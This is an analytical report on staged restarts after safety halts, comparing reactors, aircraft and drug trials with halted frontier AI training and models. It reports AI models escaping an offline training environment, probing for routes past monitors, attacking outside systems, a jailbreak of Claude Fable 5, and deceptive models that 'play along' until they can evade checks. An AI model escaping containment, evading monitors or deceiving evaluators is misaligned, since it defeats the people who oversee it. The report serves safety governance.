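On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The 20 September date comes from OpenAI's statement; NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September.

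This incident was much smaller than the one in July. But OpenAI had spent August building network controls meant to prevent any single weakness from opening a route to the internet, and a single configuration error seems to have opened one. It is unclear whether the environment involved had all the new controls. If it did, the August restart relied on containment that nobody had tested thoroughly enough.

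Before the next restart, OpenAI tested its research environments much harder by having teams of its most capable hacking agents look for weaknesses. According to the statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. They did find previously unknown software flaws and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate.

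Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that agents found flaws in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for purposes such as logging. OpenAI fixed or restricted what it found and told the affected software's suppliers. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the incident.

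The exit criterion contains the qualifications "easily" and "while hiding", so a route that was hard to exploit, or that the monitors would notice, did not prevent the restart. That is defensible if the monitors work and someone responds in time, but it made the restart depend on monitoring as well as isolation.

Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and models practise on a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI had already removed live access before 20 September, and the September model escaped from that offline environment. In October OpenAI enforced the rule better, though many headlines presented the rule itself as new.

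The rule is strong because it does not depend on a model's good behaviour. OpenAI says the rule will remain until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* pointed out that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. On 22 October, with training already under way again, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Neither appears to have verified the fixes, and unlike the NRC's staff at Three Mile Island, neither could have refused the restart.

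### The proposal for safety cases

While its training was paused, OpenAI proposed a more formal condition for future runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-backed argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use to show that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an aspiration and acknowledged that a safety case for an AI model would be hard to make as rigorous as theirs, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

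The proposal would give several senior managers a veto over a run, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. That would be a firmer safeguard than the August rule, which expected people to pause the activity themselves.

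The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists further measures. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. To guard against models that behave well only when tested, they would also track whether models realise they are being tested, and block a run if this awareness reaches a set level. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them fully and still release a model too early.

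Everyone with a veto would work for the developer. Mowshowitz doubted the proposal would be enough but thought it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented it. By 23 October, OpenAI said it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation could go ahead, and that each safety case would include large-scale attacks by its own agents. It has not said whether the restart on 1 October had a safety case, and it does not seem to have published one.

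On 18 November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model needs a safety review to move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another to move from there to release. The decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The paper identifies who has authority over releases more clearly than any of OpenAI's accounts of its restarts did. However, "may" leaves unclear when the advisory group has to be involved, and OpenAI has not published a pass mark for the reviews.

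US government guidance also leaves the decision with the developer. On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary practices for AI systems that escape their operators' control, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reported. The agencies recommend that developers check that their monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work before restarting agents. They also recommend bringing in independent auditors and resuming only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. The practical checks are sensible, and OpenAI could have published the results of such checks for its October restart without revealing any weaknesses.

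OpenAI has since argued for rules that all developers would share, because a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold of capability. The proposal did not set the first threshold or explain how to pass the check.

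### What Anthropic paused by choice

Some of Anthropic's models also attacked outside systems during tests. Anthropic said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. This suggests the training has resumed, but it is unclear whether all of it has, whether the external evaluations have restarted, or what Anthropic required before allowing any of this work to continue.

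Anthropic's policy may not have required a pause. The company had committed to pause training models whose capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported.

### How the suspension of Claude Fable 5 ended

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on both. Anthropic had to cut off access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

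The order restricted only some users and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic gave its own account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, and it called the shutdown "a misunderstanding" (TechRadar, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*).

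Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older Claude model. Anthropic said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

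On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of US organisations. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, as Anthropic announced in a message quoted by Willison (2026), and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 access to its other partners, including those abroad.

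Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear whether the department demanded any of this in return for lifting the controls. The department did not publish a standard that Fable 5 had to meet, so the fullest account of the terms comes from Anthropic.

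The only known repair blocked the one reported bypass technique. Other techniques might still have worked, which mattered if the officials were right to be alarmed, and Anthropic itself says that it is probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to such bypasses. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same work, the repair made the public little safer while making the model somewhat worse for ordinary users.

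Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating bypasses, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would consider how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first two. Officials could use such a scale to say in advance which score would lead to a halt and what a repair had to achieve before the model could return.

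## What the cases share, and how much a clean step proves

All fourteen returns from safety halts, including a planned one at San Onofre that never went ahead, came with limits or requirements. Far fewer had a fixed waiting time or a tripwire. "None published" means the regulator or company may have set one in private.

| Return | Limit on | Steps | Dwell time | Exit criterion | Release authority | Tripwire | Did the conditions end? |
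|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island 1, 1985 | Reactor power | 40, 48, 75, then 100% | About a month each at 48% and 75% | Tests finished, problems explained | NRC regional office | None published | Yes, after three months |
| San Onofre 2, 2012 plan | Reactor power | One, to 70% | None; 150 days at most | Tube inspection | NRC | None published | Never restarted |
| 737 MAX, 2020 | Unrepaired aircraft, untrained pilots | One per aircraft | None | Repairs, training, readiness flight | FAA, for each airline | None | No, equipment rules continue |
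| 737-9 door plugs, 2024 | Flights | 40 trial inspections, then the fleet | None | Door plugs match the design | FAA, for the inspection method | None published | Yes, for each aircraft inspected |
| 737 production, 2024–26 | Aircraft built per month | 38, 42, 47 | About six months, in Boeing's plans | Six measures, thresholds unpublished | FAA | None published | No |
| Rocket, 2025–26 | Dose and patients | 3 patients, then 9 | Four weeks between the first three | Safety review, no published threshold | FDA | None published | Partly; the lower dose remains |
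| Intellia, 2026 | Who may enrol | Small trial, then large | None | None between the trials | FDA | Liver criteria in the original plan | No |
| Juno, 2016 | One chemotherapy drug | One | None | None published | FDA | None published | Second halt after four months |
| AT132, 2020–21 | Dose | One, at 37% of the old dose | None published | None published | FDA | None published | Second halt after one patient |
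| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Use of personal data | One, for all users | None | Seven measures | None; the ban lapsed | Not specified | Unclear since a court annulled the fine |
| Cruise, 2023–24 | Driverless cars | Manual, then supervised | None published | Not published | California DMV, for driverless permits | None published | Owner closed the business |
| Grok in three Asian countries, 2026 | All access | One | None | Promises from X and xAI | National regulators | Further violations, in Indonesia | Not announced |
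| OpenAI training, August 2026 | Training runs | Smaller runs, then the largest | None published | Isolation and monitoring in place | OpenAI | Security alert not cleared in 30 minutes | Second halt after 23 days |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | All access | Some US users of Mythos 5, then all users of Fable 5 | None | New classifier, no published standard | US Commerce Department | None published | Partly; Mythos 5 stayed restricted |

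An outside authority had to agree to all of these returns except OpenAI's training and ChatGPT in Italy. Conditions ended soonest where an inspector could look at a physical object, such as a door plug, and lasted longer where the worry was how a factory or a drug would perform over many months.

Juno, Astellas and OpenAI each made a specific repair but had to halt again after a failure of the same general kind. OpenAI had also restarted in stages, so a staged restart alone does not guarantee that such a failure won't recur.

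None of the regulators or companies seems to have published a calculation of how much a step could reveal. Software companies sometimes do this for ordinary updates. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes releases that go to 1, 5, 20 and then 50 percent of users. A statistical test runs every hour, and the system reverses the release if an important measure gets significantly worse. One version of the method sets the size of each step according to the smallest change engineers want to detect. The same reasoning applies to reactors and drug trials, although a step there can reveal much less.

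### The most that a clean run can rule out

Suppose that every exposure, whether a flight, a patient or a use of a product, has the same chance *p* of ending in some harmful event, and that the outcome of one does not affect the next. The chance of *n* clean exposures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

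*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean exposures | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 3 | 63% | no use |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Rocket's first three patients after the restart therefore leave an upper bound of 63 percent on the rate of dangerous reactions. If the treatment caused such a reaction in half of all patients, three in a row would escape it one time in eight. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2016), in *AplusB*, give a higher bound of 70.76 percent for three clean patients, because they use a two-sided range that allows 2.5 percent error at each end instead of 5 percent at the top.

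Hanley, a Canadian statistician, explained the 3/*n* rule to doctors in 1983 in a paper that asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* repeats his advice for surgeons, who might otherwise call a technique safe because they have not yet seen it fail. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance tells companies to apply the rule when a side effect was absent from trials and appeared only after the drug went on sale. This can make a very rare side effect look more common than it is.

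The bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Nobody at Rocket or the FDA should have believed that 63 percent of patients would be harmed, since most people who had received higher doses of the same therapy had not had these complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds as cautious guesses can backfire when people base decisions on them. They say it is "better to be candid than conservative", and would rather researchers state everything they already know and combine it with the new results.

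They have a point, but after a safety halt the earlier knowledge includes the harm that caused the halt. The people who want to resume usually also decide how much weight the reassuring part of that knowledge deserves. The plain bound is a useful check on their judgement because it does not depend on it.

### Why the 3+3 design passes a dose that harms 30 percent

In most first trials of cancer drugs, doctors raise the dose by a rule called 3+3. They give three patients a dose and watch for severe side effects. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* sets out the rule:

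- If none of the three has a severe side effect, the next group gets a higher dose.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the dose goes up only if none of those three is harmed.
- If two or more are harmed at any point, the trial stops.

Take a dose that harms 30 percent of patients. The chance that all three escape is 0.7³, or 0.343. The chance that exactly one is harmed is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.441, and the next three then have to escape as well, which again has a chance of 0.343. So the dose passes with a probability of:

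0.343 + (0.441 × 0.343) = 0.494

A dose that harms about three patients in ten passes about half the time. By the same calculation, a dose that harms one patient in ten passes 91 percent of the time, one that harms one in five passes 71 percent of the time, and one that harms one in two passes 17 percent of the time. Wheeler and colleagues define the tipping point as the rate of harm at which a dose is equally likely to pass or fail, and they put it at 29.7 percent for this design.

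In a hypothetical trial with four doses that harmed 5, 10, 33 and 60 percent of patients, about one patient in ten would receive the most dangerous dose. Half the time, though, the trial would settle on the second dose, which harmed only 10 percent. The rule can go too high or stop too low because three or six people are too few to tell these doses apart.

This rule is more reasonable than it sounds for cancer drugs, because doctors are looking for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Many researchers define that as the dose that causes severe but manageable side effects in about 30 percent of patients. It would be a bad rule for a trial that had stopped because of deaths, since a treatment that killed one patient in ten would pass 91 percent of the time.

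### What smaller steps buy

Now take a fault that strikes once in 10,000 uses, and a product that returns in three steps.

| Uses in the step | Chance that the fault appears | Expected events |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 10 |

The first step will probably miss the fault. The second produces about one event on average, so it finds the fault more often than not, but only the third is nearly certain to find it. The chance that the first two steps both miss the fault is one in three.

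The benefit of stages depends on how soon people learn of an event. If they find out only when they review the results at the end of each step, and stop if anything has gone wrong, the three steps produce 4.3 events on average, against 11.1 if all 111,000 uses had gone ahead at once. Adding intermediate steps of 3,000 and 30,000 uses cuts the average to 1.9, even though the full plan then includes more uses. But if staff saw every event immediately and could stop at once, they would stop after the first event whatever the size of the step, and the stages would add little. Stages matter most when harm takes time to appear or to be reported to the people who can stop it.

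The size of the steps also has to suit how often the fault occurs. If it occurred once in 100 uses, the first step of 1,000 uses would cause about ten events, so a cautious operator would begin with far fewer. If it occurred once in a million uses, it would have a 90 percent chance of not appearing in any of the three steps.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much larger the next step should be for self-driving vehicles. The calculation starts with the probability that the system has no dangerous fault, which engineers must judge from its design and testing. Nobody knows how often a fault, if there is one, causes failures, so the calculation assumes the worst case, a rate low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden so far but high enough to cause a failure soon.

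With a 90 percent starting probability, a clean period gives about 94 percent confidence that a further period five times as long will also be clean. With a 50 percent starting probability, it gives 95 percent confidence only for a further period a fifth as long. For 95 percent confidence in a tenfold step, like those in the table above, the starting probability must be 93 percent. For a hundredfold step it must be 95 percent, so nearly all of the confidence has to come from what engineers knew before the clean period began.

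After a failure, engineers have good reason to be less confident that their system is safe than they were at its first launch. This is a reason to take smaller steps after a halt than during the original rollout, unless the repair is very well understood. A clean record also supports a shorter period of further operation if the fleet is growing. In the 90 percent case, one clean year supports five more years with a fixed number of vehicles, but only about a year and a half if the fleet keeps growing at a steady rate.

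This calculation is best justified for simple systems. Bishop and colleagues do not think a complex system built on machine learning has a substantial chance of being free of faults. For such systems, their method gives a fair approximation only for a short early period. A single accident in that period removes all the confidence the method had built up. They consider this reasonable, since an acceptable vehicle should hardly ever have an accident so early.

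### What counting leaves out

Patients count towards the bound only once doctors have watched them for long enough. Suppose a reaction takes six weeks to appear, and doctors treat one patient every four weeks. When the third patient receives the drug, only the first has passed six weeks, so the sample for that reaction is one patient and the bound is 95 percent, not 63. Four weeks later, two patients have passed six weeks and the bound is 78 percent. The 3+3 design has the same weakness. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* describes doctors entering patients at least seven days apart and judging each dose by the side effects in the first cycle of treatment.

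When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied for how long. The first question also applies outside medicine. A step can look clean because staff did not report a problem, as at Palisades.

The detail of the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. They found that coarse logs, which might record that the software failed but not whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a real danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

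Their model also assumes that successive decisions are independent, which they admit is approximate at best. If thirty exposures are really three situations repeated ten times each, the bound is 63 percent, the same as for three exposures, instead of 10 percent. Runs of an AI model may be even more alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reaches the odd result that, if tests may be correlated, a long record with some failures can eventually make an assessor almost certain that the failure rate is below a limit, presumably because scattered failures are a sign that the tests are not copies of one another.

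Some faults arise only at higher exposure. Three Mile Island Unit 1 ran at 75 percent power for a month before it reached a limit at 88 percent. The Los Angeles Times' *Restarted TMI Unit Can’t Reach 100% of Power* quoted a company spokeswoman: "We didn't know before now." This slightly understates what the company knew, since it had expected the deposits in its steam generators to cause trouble. But no number of days at 75 percent could have shown exactly where the next limit was.

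Evidence from one setting carries over only partly to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to a setting that is probably no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the car's safety is 84 percent. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this to only about 90 percent, and more scenarios from the old setting hardly raise it further.

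A changed product raises the same problem. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues considered a new version of a car whose predecessor had driven 69 million miles without a death (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). Even if they were 80 percent confident that the new version was safer, it needed a great many clean miles of its own to support the most ambitious safety claim. This is one reason the FDA could reasonably leave Rocket's earlier patients out of the count.

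### Why one readiness flight cannot measure a crash rate

Each 737 MAX had to make one readiness flight after its repairs. At 95 percent confidence, one clean flight shows only that the chance of a crash per flight is below 95 percent. Even if all 72 US-registered aircraft made their flights without trouble, and each flight were a fair sample of airline service, the upper bound would be about 4 percent, or one crash in every 25 flights. An aircraft that crashed once in 100,000 flights would be far too dangerous for any airline, yet it would pass a single test flight 99,999 times in 100,000. Ruling out that rate would take about 300,000 clean flights.

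The official target is stricter still. US and European rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour, and by the same arithmetic, showing this would take three billion clean hours. For road vehicles, Bishop and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no more deadly than the average US driver. Western civil aviation regulators therefore require evidence that the manufacturer followed strict practices in creating and checking a complex design, rather than statistical proof that it is free of dangerous faults.

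For a known fault, engineering analysis can do much better than counting. Two crashes are too few to estimate a crash rate well, but according to the FAA, what investigators learned from them was enough for Boeing to redesign MCAS. Engineers can test the software with false sensor readings in a simulator as often as they like, instead of waiting hundreds of thousands of flights for a sensor to fail. But the analysis can be wrong, as Mitsubishi's was at San Onofre.

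Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put a number on that possibility and name the 737 MAX as an example of how badly wrong an assessment can be. Suppose regulators are 99 percent sure that an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure is at most one in a billion per flight. If they are wrong, it could be as high as one in a thousand. The overall upper limit on the risk of the next flight is then:

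(0.99 × 0.000000001) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

The combined probability is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the official figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the 1 percent chance that the assessment is wrong, so lowering the official figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

Clean operation reduces that doubt slowly. In another of their examples, assessors begin 80 percent sure that the chance of an accident is at most one in 100,000 per mission. They need 1,000 clean missions before they can put the overall risk at one in 10,000, which is still ten times the claimed limit. One readiness flight barely changes that estimate. It is still worth making because it can reveal faults that show up on almost any flight, such as a disconnected sensor or a seal that dried out in storage.

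## How a halted AI model could be redeployed in steps

A reactor operator controls exposure mainly through one number, the power level. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can adjust several things separately:

- who may use the model, such as a few of its own staff, approved testers or anyone with an account
- how many people use it, and how many requests each may send in an hour
- which tools it has and what it may do with them, such as read a file, change it or make a payment
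- which parts of the company's network or the internet it can reach
- how long it may work before a person checks on it
- who may hold a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) includes most of these in a toolkit for restricting a model that has gone wrong, along with output filters, bans on high-stakes uses and, as a last resort, destroying the model. A company bringing a model back can loosen the same limits in reverse order.

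The limits affect one another. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises only the number of requests that users may send per hour, after a long period of safe use, but this in effect releases a new product. Agents built on the model used to stall a few minutes into each hour. Now they work, startups sell them widely, and people use them to destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets.

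### A ladder for a halted agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that writes code and does office work, often for hours without supervision. During a routine job, the agent finds a password in a file and uses it to log in to a server that nobody asked it to touch. The company halts the model, traces the fault and retrains it. The two tables below show how the model could return in five steps. The numbers are illustrative, and no developer or regulator has adopted them. The steps in a real case would depend on how much harm the model could do.

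The ladder counts serious breaches, meaning any attempt by the agent, successful or not, to get unauthorized access, hide what it has done or disable a check. OpenAI was more lenient when it replayed its long-running model's earlier failures. The model had tried, without a good reason, to connect to other employees' machines, and failed only because the machines blocked it. OpenAI rated this low-severity.

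| Step | Users | What the agent may do | Network | Longest run without a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline internal use | 30 staff | Work on copies of files | None | 30 minutes |
| 2. Wider internal use | 300 staff | Work on live company files; a person approves each change | Listed company services | 2 hours |
| 3. Outside testers | 3,000 people at 20 organisations | Work on testers' files and email; a person approves anything it sends or deletes | Listed websites | 4 hours |
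| 4. Limited release | 30,000 customers | Whatever the customer permits; a person approves payments and deletions | Open internet | 8 hours |
| 5. General release | All customers | As in step 4 | Open internet | 8 hours |

The weights stay with the company throughout.

| Step | Dwell time | Exit criterion | Release authority | Tripwire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 weeks | 3,000 tasks with no serious breach, including repeats of the job that went wrong | The company's head of safety | Serious breach: full halt |
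| 2 | 6 weeks | 30,000 tasks with no serious breach | Head of safety and an outside evaluator, who must both agree | Serious breach: back to step 1 |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 300,000 tasks with no serious breach; every complaint from testers investigated | Outside evaluator | Serious breach, or an hour of missing logs: back to step 2 |
| 4 | 8 weeks | 3 million tasks with no serious breach; minor breaches in fewer than 1 task in 1,000 | The regulator that ordered the halt, or the evaluator if the company halted itself | Serious breach, or an alert that nobody answers in 30 minutes: back to step 3 |
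| 5 | 6 months of extra monitoring | No serious breach | As in step 4 | Serious breach: back to step 4; a second one: full halt |

Before step 1, the company would give the outside evaluator a written explanation of the fault. Juno and Astellas both restarted trials based on explanations that were wrong or incomplete, and an outsider has less reason than the company to accept the most convenient explanation.

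Step 1 mainly tests the repair. At step 2 the agent does real work, where unexpected faults are more likely to appear. OpenAI found its long-running model's misbehaviour this way after its tests had missed it. Step 3 adds people who use the agent in ways its developers would not, and who have to follow the same network rules as the company. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had misconfigured the model's internet access, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

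At steps 2 to 4, the company would give the new permissions to a tenth of the users first and add the rest a week later. If something went wrong in that week, the company would know that the new permissions were probably responsible. Rocket, by contrast, changed its drugs and its dose together and can't tell which change helped.

A person still approves payments and deletions after general release, because returning to an earlier step does not undo them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before switching on a new version, and controlling those actions more strictly.

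A clean record applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, so if the company changes the model, its tools or its standing instructions partway through, it should start counting again. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) similarly argues that a company should roll back a model together with the code and data it depends on, because their versions have to match. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved poorly weeks after its predecessor had tested well, which is a reason to be strict about restarting the count.

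### What the numbers can show

Each step up to the fourth has ten times as many tasks as the one before. If the tasks are varied enough, then by the zero-event bound, 3,000 clean tasks suggest that the agent commits a serious breach in at most about one task in 1,000, and 3 million suggest at most about one in a million.

Suppose the retraining only partly worked, and the agent still commits a serious breach once in 10,000 tasks on average. It would have about a 74 percent chance of getting through step 1 without a serious breach, but only a 5 percent chance of getting through step 2 without one. If the company had gone straight to step 4 and nobody had intervened, the agent would have committed about 300 serious breaches.

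A strict criterion will also stop some good models. An agent that commits a serious breach once in ten million tasks would still have about a one-in-four chance of failing step 4. Its developer would then want to loosen the criterion, much as GPU Nuclear raised the water-level limit at Three Mile Island when the limit hindered its work. The developer should need the release authority's approval to do so.

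Tenfold increases in the number of tasks are rather large steps for a model that has already failed. According to Bishop and colleagues' calculation, engineers would need to be very confident in the repair before taking one. A less confident company could triple the number of tasks at each step instead, but the return to full use would take longer.

### Who decides, and who can stop it

The company's own staff can decide the first step alone, but not the later ones, because people who want their model back are likely to be optimistic evaluators, even if they are honest. A simulation in *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests how much that optimism can matter. When the evaluator was very optimistic, a simple acceptance rule let a harmful update through in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, each with ten possible updates. A stricter rule never did, but with the smallest samples, of 5,000, it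 had only a 53 to 76 percent chance of recognising a good update.

The outside evaluator needs a written right to refuse, which METR and Redwood Research did not have when OpenAI restarted its training in October 2026. It should also publish each decision with the results behind it. A regulator with the power and expertise would be a better release authority, because a company could still choose a friendly evaluator.

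The tripwires should work automatically where the model can do damage quickly. The 30-minute limit at step 4 resembles OpenAI's rule for serious security alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the company extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools after 7 August.

People also need to be able to stop the redeployment. O'Brien and colleagues point to the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line halt it. At Palisades, staff had criteria for stopping work but did not always report conditions that met them. Any tester could stop a step on the ladder, and the company would need the release authority's approval to restart it.

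### Where the comparison with reactors and drug trials fails

A hosted model, which a company offers only through its own servers, is in some ways easier to bring back safely than a reactor or a drug. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit that publishes guidance for AI developers, notes that the company can restrict access to such a model and monitor its use. Doctors can't take back an infusion, but a company can cut off a user in minutes. It can also log every task, so it doesn't have to rely on users to report what went wrong.

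Withdrawal can still fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollback on agents that control robots when conditions changed after an upgrade. Returning to the earlier version succeeded in 79.6 percent of attempts. The figure does not carry over to office agents, which have no sensors or motors, but a company should still rehearse going back a step before relying on that option.

Withdrawing a model also gets harder as customers come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft's chatbot Tay lasted 16 hours and Meta's Galactica model three days, too little time for many businesses to build on either. An agent that had returned to step 5 would be much harder to withdraw.

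None of these advantages exist if a model's weights are public, because anyone can run a copy that the developer can't limit, log or switch off. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their guide because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A company can avoid this problem by keeping the weights private during the return, as the ladder assumes, but not if they have already been released or leaked. The objection stands for those models, because nobody could really halt them.

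Another difference is that every copy of a model has the same faults. An input that sets off a fault in one copy could set it off in thousands of others within minutes, while a dangerous drug usually harms only some patients. Shared faults make the early steps more informative, because the 30 staff at step 1 use the same model that customers will use, whereas the first few patients in a trial may all happen to lack the trait that makes the drug dangerous. The 737 MAX aircraft also shared a fault, and the FAA dealt with it by grounding them all. The ladder can deal with shared faults in a similar way if its tripwires stop every copy at once, though many copies can still do a lot of harm before the first alert.

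A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a deceptive model might "play along" until it could evade the checks. The agent does real work from step 2 onwards, so it has fewer clues that it is being tested, and the limits on its network access hold whatever it is trying to do. But a model could guess from its narrow permissions that it was on probation, and some kinds of misbehaviour are possible only with broad permissions. The ladder can limit the harm such a model does, but a long clean record can't rule out that the model is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

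Some abilities appear only when a model has tools. According to O'Brien and colleagues, new tools and new ways of running a model as an agent can make it more capable long after its release, without a new base model. The ladder handles this fairly well because it adds tools and permissions gradually, and a company could send a new tool back to step 2 while the rest of the service continued. However, customers connect a hosted model to software that its developer has never seen. The developer can restrict those connections but can't test them all, so part of the objection still applies after general release.

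The last objection is that delay helps rivals. The ladder takes at least 22 weeks to reach general release, not counting the reviews. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, so a model that took five months to return might be obsolete by then. OpenAI says its stricter security standards for research have already "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". O'Brien and colleagues worry that a company that withdraws a model will fall behind less careful competitors.

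A company can reduce the cost of a slow return by letting an older model serve its customers in the meantime, and a second halt could cost it more than the slow return. But these are not very strong replies to the objection that rivals gain from the delay, and Cruise's owner gave up partway through a careful return. Boeing had a powerful rival in Airbus throughout the 737 MAX grounding, but it could not simply hurry because the FAA decided when the aircraft could fly. The objection holds for a company that sets its own steps until a rule binds its rivals too.

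### What the law says about a return

The European Union has the broadest powers. *Article 93* of its AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office can hold talks with the provider first. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers commitments during the talks, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

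*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. In urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if the provider appears to have broken the AI Act and there is a risk of serious damage. It can also reopen a closed case if the provider has broken a binding commitment or given misleading information, or if the model's risks have changed significantly.

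The Commission could use these powers to run a conditional resumption. A binding commitment could limit a model's users or tools, and the Commission could reopen the case after a breach, though it would not have to. But neither text specifies what a provider must show before a withdrawn model can return, or how long the Commission may take to decide. The commitments arise in talks held before the Commission requests a measure, so they seem more useful for avoiding a withdrawal than for ending one.

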